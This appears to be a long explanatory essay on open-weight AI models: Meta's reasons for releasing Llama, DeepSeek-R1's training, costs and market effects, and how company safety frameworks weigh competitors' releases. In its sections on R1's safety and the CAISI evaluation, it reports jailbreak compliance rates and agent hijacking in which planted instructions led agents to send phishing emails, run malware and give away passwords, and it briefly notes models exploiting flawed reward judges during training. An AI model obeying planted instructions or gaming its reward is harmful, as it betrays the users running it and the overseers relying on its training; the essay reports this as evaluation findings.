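Xu and colleagues offer a theory in which a leading developer can have reason to open its model. The developer sells to a company that builds a product on the model, knowing that a competitor will arrive later. The customer gradually learns how to get good results from the first model, which makes switching harder. If that learning is weak, keeping the customer would mean giving up too much revenue, so the developer opens fully, charges a high fee and earns what it can before the customer switches. If learning is stronger, it restricts openness to keep the customer. If learning is very strong, it cuts the fee and opens up again, though not completely. Openness here includes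 documentation and tools as well as weights, and the developer collects a fee in every case, so the theory fits a seller of API access better than it fits Meta.

None of these four papers models a trailing company releasing its model's weights to take revenue from a leader. Habibi leaves competition between AI developers to future research, Qiu and colleagues omit it, and Jamison and Yu's data include no closed models. The papers support the claim that releasing Llama's weights was cheap for Meta, but whether Meta also did it to hurt OpenAI and Google remains a matter of interpretation.

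### Did the free work come back to Meta?

Zuckerberg and Sernau both assumed that outsiders' work would benefit Meta. Habibi looked for an increase in that work by comparing about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub with 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI. After Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, the researchers' activity dipped for a week and then rose. Habibi estimates the increase at 40% to 140%, depending on the method and the period. However, the researchers' activity was already growing somewhat faster than the other programmers' before the announcement, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after it. When Habibi counted only activity before GPT-4's release, the effect was smaller but still present. Because LLaMA leaked a week after the announcement, Habibi can't separate the effect of Meta's limited release from that of the leak.

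More research in general does not necessarily produce a better Llama. Jamison and Yu estimate that 100 additional developers building on a model are associated with a 0.05 increase in the quality of its successor, on the same scale from 0 to 1. But the models in that part of their data had only about 24 such developers on average, which implies an increase of roughly 0.01.

Jamison and Yu also conclude that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs, so companies must be counting on later ones. For Meta, the estimated immediate payoff was so small that they could not distinguish it from zero, whereas Alibaba's was clearly positive. This fits Zuckerberg's account of openness as a long-term investment. However, Jamison and Yu could not observe the costs of openness, so they inferred them by assuming that each company had chosen the most profitable degree of openness.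 If Meta had some other motive, such as attracting staff, they could easily have counted it as expected future profit.

### Recruitment, research culture and regulation

One of Meta's stated motives was hiring. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that researchers want to work on open systems that many people will use, and that this helped Meta hire the best of them. This is plausible, but openness can't have been decisive. Sernau complained in his memo that senior researchers were steadily leaving Google for OpenAI, which was closed. Openness did not always keep researchers at Meta, since two of LLaMA's authors left in 2023 to help found Mistral.

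Meta's research culture explains the first LLaMA better than it explains the later models. Its AI laboratory had long shared papers and software, and giving weights to approved researchers was a natural extension. But Google and Microsoft had the same habit, and Google still kept its best models closed. Habibi counted the GitHub repositories that companies had published alongside papers on language models, and found 199 from Microsoft, 118 from Google and 91 from Meta.

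A company might also open its models to escape regulation. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation requirements, and Qiu and colleagues calculate how large such an incentive has to be to work. In their theory, the penalty for staying closed has to be higher for better models, because the developer of a better model gives up more revenue by opening it and spends more on releasing it safely. An exemption should therefore persuade developers of weaker models first.

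The EU AI Act's exemption for open models doesn't explain the release of Llama 2, which came out before the EU had agreed on the Act. The exemption would not have helped the largest Llama 3.1 model much either, because it doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25. Regulation may have mattered in a different way. Habibi's theory predicts that a company with a small lead over the free models gains from a thriving open community, while one with a large lead gains from holding that community back, for instance by lobbying for restrictions. Zuckerberg accused closed developers of doing this. By the same reasoning, Meta had a commercial interest in arguing that open models were safe.

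### Meta's safety argument

The argument should still be judged on its merits. In the letter, Zuckerberg distinguished accidental harm from deliberate harm. He expected open models to cause fewer accidents because many more people can examine them, and he pointed out that open-source software has historically been more secure for that reason. Much of the world's computing depends on Linux, even though nobody can recall copies of it either.

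The comparison with software is only partly convincing. A programmer can find a mistake by reading source code, but nobody can find a fault by reading 405 billion numbers. Having the weights helps researchers run experiments that an API would not allow, but they still can't inspect a model nearly as well as they can inspect a program. The people at risk are also different. A bug in Linux mostly endangers those who run it, so they want it fixed, whereas misuse of a model usually harms someone other than the person running it.

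On deliberate harm, Zuckerberg argued that governments and large companies have far more computing power than criminals, so if everybody has similar models, the larger side can run more of them and keep the smaller side in check. This works where scale helps the defender, as in removing fake accounts or finding security holes before attackers do. It works less well for something like a biological weapon, where an attacker has to succeed only once and the defence depends more on vaccines and hospitals than on computers. As for China, he thought closing American models would mostly disadvantage Americans, since spies could steal the weights anyway. Meta added in a companion post, quoted in Geek News Central's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues That ‘Open Source AI’ Is The Path Forward* (2024), that openness prevents a few companies from concentrating power. This last argument doesn't depend on whether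 models are misused, so people who worry about misuse can accept it.

Before releasing Llama 3.1, Meta also tested whether the model would help people plan a chemical or biological attack. Pairs of volunteers spent six hours planning a fictitious attack, some with only the internet and others with Llama as well, and Meta reported that Llama made no significant difference. The test measured marginal risk, meaning the risk Llama added beyond that of the internet alone. The result supports releasing that model, but it is weak evidence about more capable ones.

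In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything Meta made, and that Meta would hold a model back if its abilities made release irresponsible. In July 2025, citing the risks of superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025).

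## January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 and the response of closed developers

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. It also published the training method. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. OpenAI had first released o1 four months earlier, without publishing its weights or training method. By Habibi's reasoning, DeepSeek should have kept R1 closed, because it was far better at hard mathematics than the free models available at the time.

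R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. While doing so, they can check a step, find a mistake and try another approach.

### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek (2025) announced R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, in a short notice. It also released R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and six smaller models distilled from R1, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Four of the six were based on Alibaba's Qwen models and two on Meta's Llama, so outsiders were building on Llama, as Zuckerberg had hoped. Meta's licence asked for names that begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek put its own name first and called the two Llama-based models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama.

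DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Unlike Meta's licence, it doesn't exclude competitors or provide for deletion after a breach, so DeepSeek gave up even the legal means of recall. According to the English version of the announcement in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, DeepSeek also changed the terms of its hosted service so that customers could train other models on R1's answers. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' answers to build competing models.

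### How DeepSeek trained it

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the company first trained R1-Zero. It started from the base version of its V3 model, which had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) but had not yet gone through post-training. DeepSeek skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers and went straight to reinforcement learning, on the theory that human examples might limit the ways of reasoning a model could discover.

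In each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program scored the answers. For mathematics, it compared the final result with the known solution, and for programming, it ran the code on test cases. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but the program did not score the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to score answers here, because a model trained that way for long enough tends to find answers that get high scores without deserving them.

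The next part is called group relative policy optimization. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the reward for one answer, the mean and standard deviation cover all 16 rewards, and A is the answer's "advantage". Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so training needs questions the model gets right only some of the time. Two other terms in the formula stop the model from changing too much at once. The usual alternative needs a second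 model, about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will do. Comparing answers within a group avoids this, which saves a lot of memory and computing.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number, so a program can check it. R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of its several answers to each problem. The model's written reasoning also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had trained the model to use them.

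R1-Zero was hard to read, switched between English and Chinese, and was weak at tasks like writing. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It collected about 600,000 correct, readable solutions from the resulting model, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned on all of them.
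4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

Rules can't score helpfulness, so in the last stage DeepSeek had to use neural networks as judges after all. It used these judges only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because the model began to exploit their flaws. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that this kind of reward is feasible only after earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, against 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek had filtered test questions out of its training data, but the filter could have missed reworded copies. The 2025 contest is a cleaner test because it took place after the training. R1 solved 75% of those problems and o1 solved 80%.

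DeepSeek distilled the six smaller models by fine-tuning them on the 800,000 examples from the third stage, without reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored only 47.0%. For a small developer, copying a strong model's reasoning was cheaper than repeating the reinforcement learning and gave better results.

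### What it cost

DeepSeek disclosed the cost of R1 in September 2025, when Nature published Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The total was $294,000, made up of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and $82,000 for R1 itself. These figures assume that an hour on one Nvidia H800 processor costs $2.

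The cost figures for R1 leave out its base model, V3. The programmer Simon Willison noted in December 2024 that training V3 cost less than $6 million and took about 2.8 million processor-hours, roughly an eleventh of what Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. The work specific to R1 took another 147,000 processor-hours, about 5% of the total. None of this includes salaries, buying the processors or failed experiments. Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating the cost, but the research group Epoch AI found that implausible.

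### Why the method mattered as much as the weights

R1's weights were out of date within months, but its method works on other models. DeepSeek tried it on a small Qwen mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 came out, so the model could not have learned from o1's reasoning. DeepSeek's version scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version.

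OpenAI's lead in reasoning had depended partly on other companies not knowing how o1 worked. After DeepSeek published R1's training method in January 2025, any company with a good base model and a large set of checkable questions could try it. Deleting every copy of R1 would not have changed that. DeepSeek could have published the method without the weights, and this alone would have had some of the same effect on competitors. Releasing the weights also gave other companies a finished model they could run and sell immediately, and a free source of reasoning examples for distillation.

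The published account of R1's training is incomplete. In Springer Nature Communities' *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an admiring critic points out that the paper gives the quantities of mathematics problems and code used in training but not their sources. The base model, V3, may also have learned from OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3's training web pages contained many answers written by those models, but denies that DeepSeek included them deliberately. OpenAI said in late January that it had seen signs of deliberate distillation. If OpenAI was right, some of R1's ability depended on OpenAI's spending, and DeepSeek's own costs understate the cost of reaching that level independently.

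### The price of one problem

On contest mathematics problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working per problem. Both companies charge for these tokens as output. The table shows what one such problem would cost if the question were 200 tokens long and every model needed as much working as R1. It includes o3-mini, which OpenAI released eleven days after R1.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One contest problem |
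|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | $0.55 | $2.19 | 1.9 cents |
| OpenAI o3-mini | $1.10 | $4.40 | 3.9 cents |
| OpenAI o1 | $15.00 | $60.00 | 53 cents |

On these assumptions, o1 costs 27 times as much as R1. The real ratio depends on how many tokens o1 needed, but o1 would have had to solve the problem in fewer than 300 to match R1's price. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, used 711 tokens on the same set of problems and got most of them wrong.

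A closed competitor's low price can be temporary. But other companies could host R1's weights, so DeepSeek could not later raise its price far above the cost of running the model without losing customers to them.

### The reactions, in order

Investors took a week to respond. On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value, a record for one day. Futurism put the total loss for technology companies at more than $1 trillion. The usual explanation is that investors expected cheap training to reduce demand for Nvidia's processors. Nvidia invests in open-weight models on the opposite assumption, that free models sell processors. The timing is a little odd, since V3's cost had been public for a month, but DeepSeek was now getting more attention. Its app had become the top free app on Apple's App Store over the weekend, according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s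 Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*.

That Monday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 on X, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025). He welcomed the new competitor and added, "we will pull up some releases." Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* took this to mean that OpenAI would fast-track those releases.

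| Date in 2025 | What the company did | Connection to DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January | Altman announces that free users of ChatGPT will get o3-mini | Followed R1 |
| 27 January | Altman promises to bring releases forward | Altman linked it to DeepSeek |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini | Already planned |
| 31 January | OpenAI prices o3-mini 63% below its predecessor, o1-mini | Followed R1 |
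| 31 January | Altman says OpenAI has been on the wrong side of history over open source | Followed R1 |
| 6 February | OpenAI shows users more of o3-mini's reasoning | Altman credited R1 |
| 24 February | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with visible reasoning, at the old price | Followed R1 |
| 31 March | OpenAI announces that it will release an open-weight model | Followed R1 |

OpenAI's release of o3-mini was not a response to R1, although it looks like one. OpenAI had announced o3 and o3-mini in December and promised o3-mini for around the end of January. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman thanked the outside safety testers, said the final version was ready, and said he expected to release it in about two weeks. OpenAI released it on 31 January.

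BGR guessed that the releases Altman promised to bring forward were related to o3. But in December OpenAI had planned to release the full o3 shortly after o3-mini, and it didn't come out until 16 April. Altman's promise is good evidence that OpenAI felt pressure, but it does little to show that any model came out sooner.

The strongest evidence that R1 directly influenced a closed developer is OpenAI's change in how much reasoning it showed users. OpenAI had shown only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage, while R1 showed its reasoning in full. Altman said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January that OpenAI would soon show a more detailed version, and he credited R1 with changing the company's mind. OpenAI did so within a week, although users still saw a rewritten version of the reasoning, which is less useful for distilling the model.

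It is harder to tell whether R1 led to free access and lower prices. Altman announced the free access three days after R1's release, which suggests a connection, but he didn't mention DeepSeek. OpenAI had already been cutting its prices for years, and it didn't change o1's price. Anthropic charged the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as for the model before it, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which was several times R1's price. If R1 put pressure on prices, the leading closed developers evidently resisted much of it. Customers may have been paying for better programming ability, reliability or a supplier outside China.

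Altman made the remark about open source in the same Reddit session, when asked whether OpenAI would publish weights. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it wasn't the highest priority. Pastor, a writer for Xataka, reported the remark under a headline that gave DeepSeek all the credit, although Altman was replying to that question. Altman did also admit in the session that OpenAI's lead had shrunk.

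Two months later OpenAI announced the open-weight model that became gpt-oss. Rao, a commentator interviewed by Fortune (2025), did not see the plan as a big reaction to DeepSeek. OpenAI's models ran only on cloud servers, so it had nothing for customers who wanted to run a model in their own data centre or on a laptop, whereas Google could offer them Gemma. OpenAI would have had this reason to release an open-weight model even without R1, though R1 had also shown those customers that they could get a strong model elsewhere.

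### Safety testing after R1

No public evidence shows that a developer shortened a safety test because of R1. This could not have happened with o3-mini, because the outside testers had finished before R1 appeared.

It is less clear whether R1 affected the testing of later models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days, and that people familiar with the work blamed competition. R1 may have been part of that competition, but so were Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, and the report did not single out DeepSeek. OpenAI also revised its safety framework that month to take competitors' releases into account, but this change to its rules is not evidence about any particular test.

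The lack of evidence that R1 weakened safeguards at closed developers is only mildly reassuring, because companies seldom publish how long they spend testing a model, and a company that had cut its testing to keep up with a competitor would have little reason to announce it. Still, the changes that people can trace to R1 in early 2025 gave users something they wanted. Showing that R1 also weakened safeguards would require evidence from inside those companies.

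### R1 with and without its filters

DeepSeek measured how much of R1's safety depended on its own servers. On its hosted service, a program checks each message against a list of keywords and flags suspicious conversations. V3 then reads the flagged ones along with a list of safety rules, and the system decides whether to withdraw the answer.

The test used 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English, first as written and then combined with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232.

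| Share of answers that were unsafe | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filters | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

The filters were crude, but they made the hosted R1 safer on this test than any closed model in the comparison. With them, DeepSeek's system refused 87.3% of the jailbreak prompts outright. The downloaded R1 was the least safe of all. Open weights alone don't explain this result, because Qwen2.5 also has open weights and did about as well as GPT-4o. R1's refusal training was weak against jailbreaks. DeepSeek advised companies hosting R1 to add similar filters, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that further fine-tuning of a public model could undo its built-in protections.

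### The US government's evaluation

On 30 September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published its own tests comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The DeepSeek models were R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1; the American ones were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*), so its results describe the models without DeepSeek's filters.

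CAISI found that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. A later page, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, lists many of the scores:

| Percentage of tasks solved | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 25.4 |
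| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 72.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 58.3 |

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". His claim is fair for hacking, but V3.1 beat Opus 4 in mathematics and, narrowly, in science, and it beat OpenAI's own open-weight model on three of these four tests. The scores also depend on the setup. DeepSeek had reported 49.2% for R1 on SWE-bench Verified, almost twice CAISI's figure. CAISI has since noted that its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and token limits.

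The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When CAISI applied a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away passwords.

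These jailbreak results matter less than they may appear, because determined attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards anyway. NIST (2026) added that caveat when it found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. Hijacking is different because the victim is the person running the agent. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so a user who upgraded from it to the newer V3.1 would have got a less secure model.

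CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. Open weights let outside developers fix this fault in a way that closed models don't. The American search company Perplexity had already fine-tuned R1 to remove its censorship and published the result in February 2025.

The cost comparison drew the most reasonable criticism. CAISI found that one American model, GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* notes that this compared V3.1 with a smaller American model, which seems fair if a customer only cares about results. But the comparison used API prices and left out people who run the weights on their own hardware. An article published on the cryptocurrency exchange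 MEXC also pointed out that DeepSeek had just released newer models at less than half the price. By May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found the newer DeepSeek model cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

Other critics objected to the framing. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, stressed that CAISI had found no malicious code, back doors or signs of the models sending data out. Hartford, who makes open-weight models, has an interest in the matter, but so did the government. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered the evaluation, and Lutnick used it to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that CAISI acknowledged limitations in its methods. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* calls R1 a "strategic shock" that led American policymakers to see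 openness as a way for adversaries to advance cheaply, and argues that policymakers drew the wrong lesson.

The jailbreak result can't be dismissed as political, because DeepSeek's own test of R1 had produced a similar result. Despite these weaknesses, downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, according to CAISI.

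## 2024 to 2026: Safety rules that depend on what competitors release

By early 2025 anyone could download R1, which had weak built-in safeguards. The developer of a similar model could argue that adding strong safeguards would achieve little, because anyone who wanted an unguarded model could already get one. Several companies had put a version of this argument into their safety frameworks, their published rules for which safeguards a model needs before release, depending on its capabilities.

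The argument rests on marginal risk. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues gave the term its best-known definition for open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). It is the additional risk of misuse that such a model creates compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. They proposed six steps for assessing it:

1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
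2. Estimate how much of the harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the new risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

In 2023, US senators complained that LLaMA would write a message from someone pretending to be a son in need of money. Fraudsters already write such messages by hand, and banks and email filters already stop some of the fraud. The model's marginal risk is how much more money parents lose because it exists, and showing that it will write the message doesn't measure that. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that most research on misuse had skipped some of the steps needed to assess marginal risk, so it could not establish how much risk open models add. They thought the evidence was clearer for sexual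 images made without the subject's consent.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, used the same idea in a report on open weights in July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. President Biden had asked for advice on powerful models whose weights are widely available. The NTIA compared their risks and benefits with those of closed models and other technologies. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but it did not rule out later restrictions. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. The NTIA also cautioned that releasing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems already exist. Companies that apply marginal risk to their own products have an incentive to ignore this warning.

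### Competitors' models as the baseline

The size of a marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes several baselines. A company can compare its model with what people do unaided, with the world at some past date, with its own previous model, or with a competitor's model. If it chooses a competitor's model, a competitor's release can change how dangerous its own model appears.

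Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table describes the versions in force that month.

| Company | What a competitor's model could affect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Which safeguards Anthropic requires after a model passes a capability threshold |
| OpenAI | The same, under four conditions |
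| Google DeepMind | How well it protects a model's weights from theft |
| Meta | Whether a model counts as critically dangerous |
| Microsoft | Whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
| Amazon | Possibly whether a model passes a capability threshold |

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote exceptions into their own safety rules. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it replaced this with a much broader exception, which applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US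 government to regulate.

OpenAI added its exception in April 2025, and summarised the conditions in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Before relaxing its requirements, OpenAI would have to:

- confirm rigorously that another developer had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards;
- acknowledge the change publicly;
- conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
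- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The last condition asks for little if the other model has open weights. Anyone can strip that model's safeguards, so even a basic filter on ChatGPT would be more protective. (OpenAI made a related comparison, which it called "differential harm", when it decided to release gpt-oss.)

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might adopt its safety protocols only if other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but kept a narrower one, under which it may protect a model's weights less strictly if the model is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The comparison makes good sense for open-weight models, the extreme case, because a thief gains little from stealing a model when an equally capable one is free. Williams and colleagues think the EU's code of practice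 for general-purpose AI also allows companies to compare their security with that of open models, but they are less sure that it allows similar comparisons for other safeguards.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025 and built the comparison into their thresholds. Under Meta's rules, a model is critically dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that model. If two models could each help a group build the same weapon, neither is essential, so on a literal reading neither is critical. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who breathes in asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would cause the disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all of them liable. It is unclear how literally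 Meta applies the definition.

Microsoft considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have, explicitly including open-weight models. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and "existing tools, such as internet search". Those tools could include other companies' models, though Amazon didn't say so.

No company appears to have announced that it lowered a safeguard under one of these clauses. OpenAI's silence is fairly good evidence that it hasn't lowered one, because it promised to acknowledge any such change. Silence from Meta, Microsoft or Amazon is weaker evidence, because under their rules a model that adds too little to what competitors already offer never reaches the threshold, so the company has no lowered safeguard to announce.

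### Anthropic reverses its starting point

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The old policy set strict safeguards for future models, which Anthropic could relax if competitors did not match them. The new one starts with weaker requirements, and Anthropic promises stronger ones only if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, but it did not lower its existing safeguards.

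Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It added that the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards in the old policy. It cited the research organisation RAND, which says that meeting its own highest standard for protecting weights is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies.

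Competitors now affect Anthropic's commitments in three situations, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July version that Anthropic still listed as current in early December:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained |
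| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that coincides with automated research doubling the pace of AI progress.

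All of these commitments would raise Anthropic's safeguards. However, a single competitor with a highly capable model and poor safeguards would cancel both promises to delay, since Anthropic would no longer be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be safe. A developer that publishes weights can't stop others from removing the safeguards, so it would find it especially hard to argue that catastrophic risk is contained. A highly capable open-weight model would therefore probably release Anthropic from both promises. Anthropic wrote that it would still strongly consider pausing in situations the table doesn't cover.

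The new policy has stricter procedures for using marginal risk. If Anthropic judges that AI companies together are imposing a high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

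Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the commitment to pause, but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and relied on the old exception, it would have been tempted to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They still worry that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

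Anthropic changed its policy in anticipation of a situation in which careful developers fall behind careless ones and the world becomes less safe, though it acknowledged in the July version that this situation "has not yet arisen". It does not appear to have used its old exception, but rewriting the policy gave it much the same freedom over future models. The number of times companies have invoked their clauses is therefore a poor measure of how much competitors influence them.

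### Testing the companies' justification

Anthropic justified its 2024 exception by arguing that if another developer was already creating a serious risk, Anthropic would add little to it. OpenAI argued that such a developer would limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. These arguments are often right about misuse. If a terrorist can already get complete instructions for a weapon from a downloaded model, a refusal from ChatGPT won't stop the attack. Safeguards also take money and time, so a company that adopts them alone may lose ground to one that doesn't. None of the six companies gave this competitive disadvantage as a reason in its framework, though Williams and colleagues suspect that it matters.

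A company relying on the argument has to judge correctly that the other model has the dangerous capability, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues consider all three judgements difficult, and no company had explained how it would make them.

Companies struggle to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stronger safeguards without having established whether the model needed them. In August 2026 it estimated that its AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, the level that counts towards its threshold for automated research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that saw the private version of Anthropic's report, thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold (METR's *Review of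 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. A competitor with only published information would have had much less evidence.

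These difficulties mostly concern closed competitors. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, as the US government's CAISI did with DeepSeek's. People can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A company that compares itself with such a model can therefore be fairly confident about that model's capabilities and safeguards, but it is harder to work out what would happen to the total risk.

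For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that all have to hold if the total is to stay level:

- **Awareness.** People planning harm must already know about the other company's model. If they know only ChatGPT, weakening ChatGPT's safeguards helps them.
- **Easy switching.** They must be able to use the other model without much trouble. A large open-weight model needs expensive hardware and some skill, though renting the hardware or using another company's hosted copy makes it easier.
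- **No benefit from combining models.** Two models together must be no more useful to them than one.

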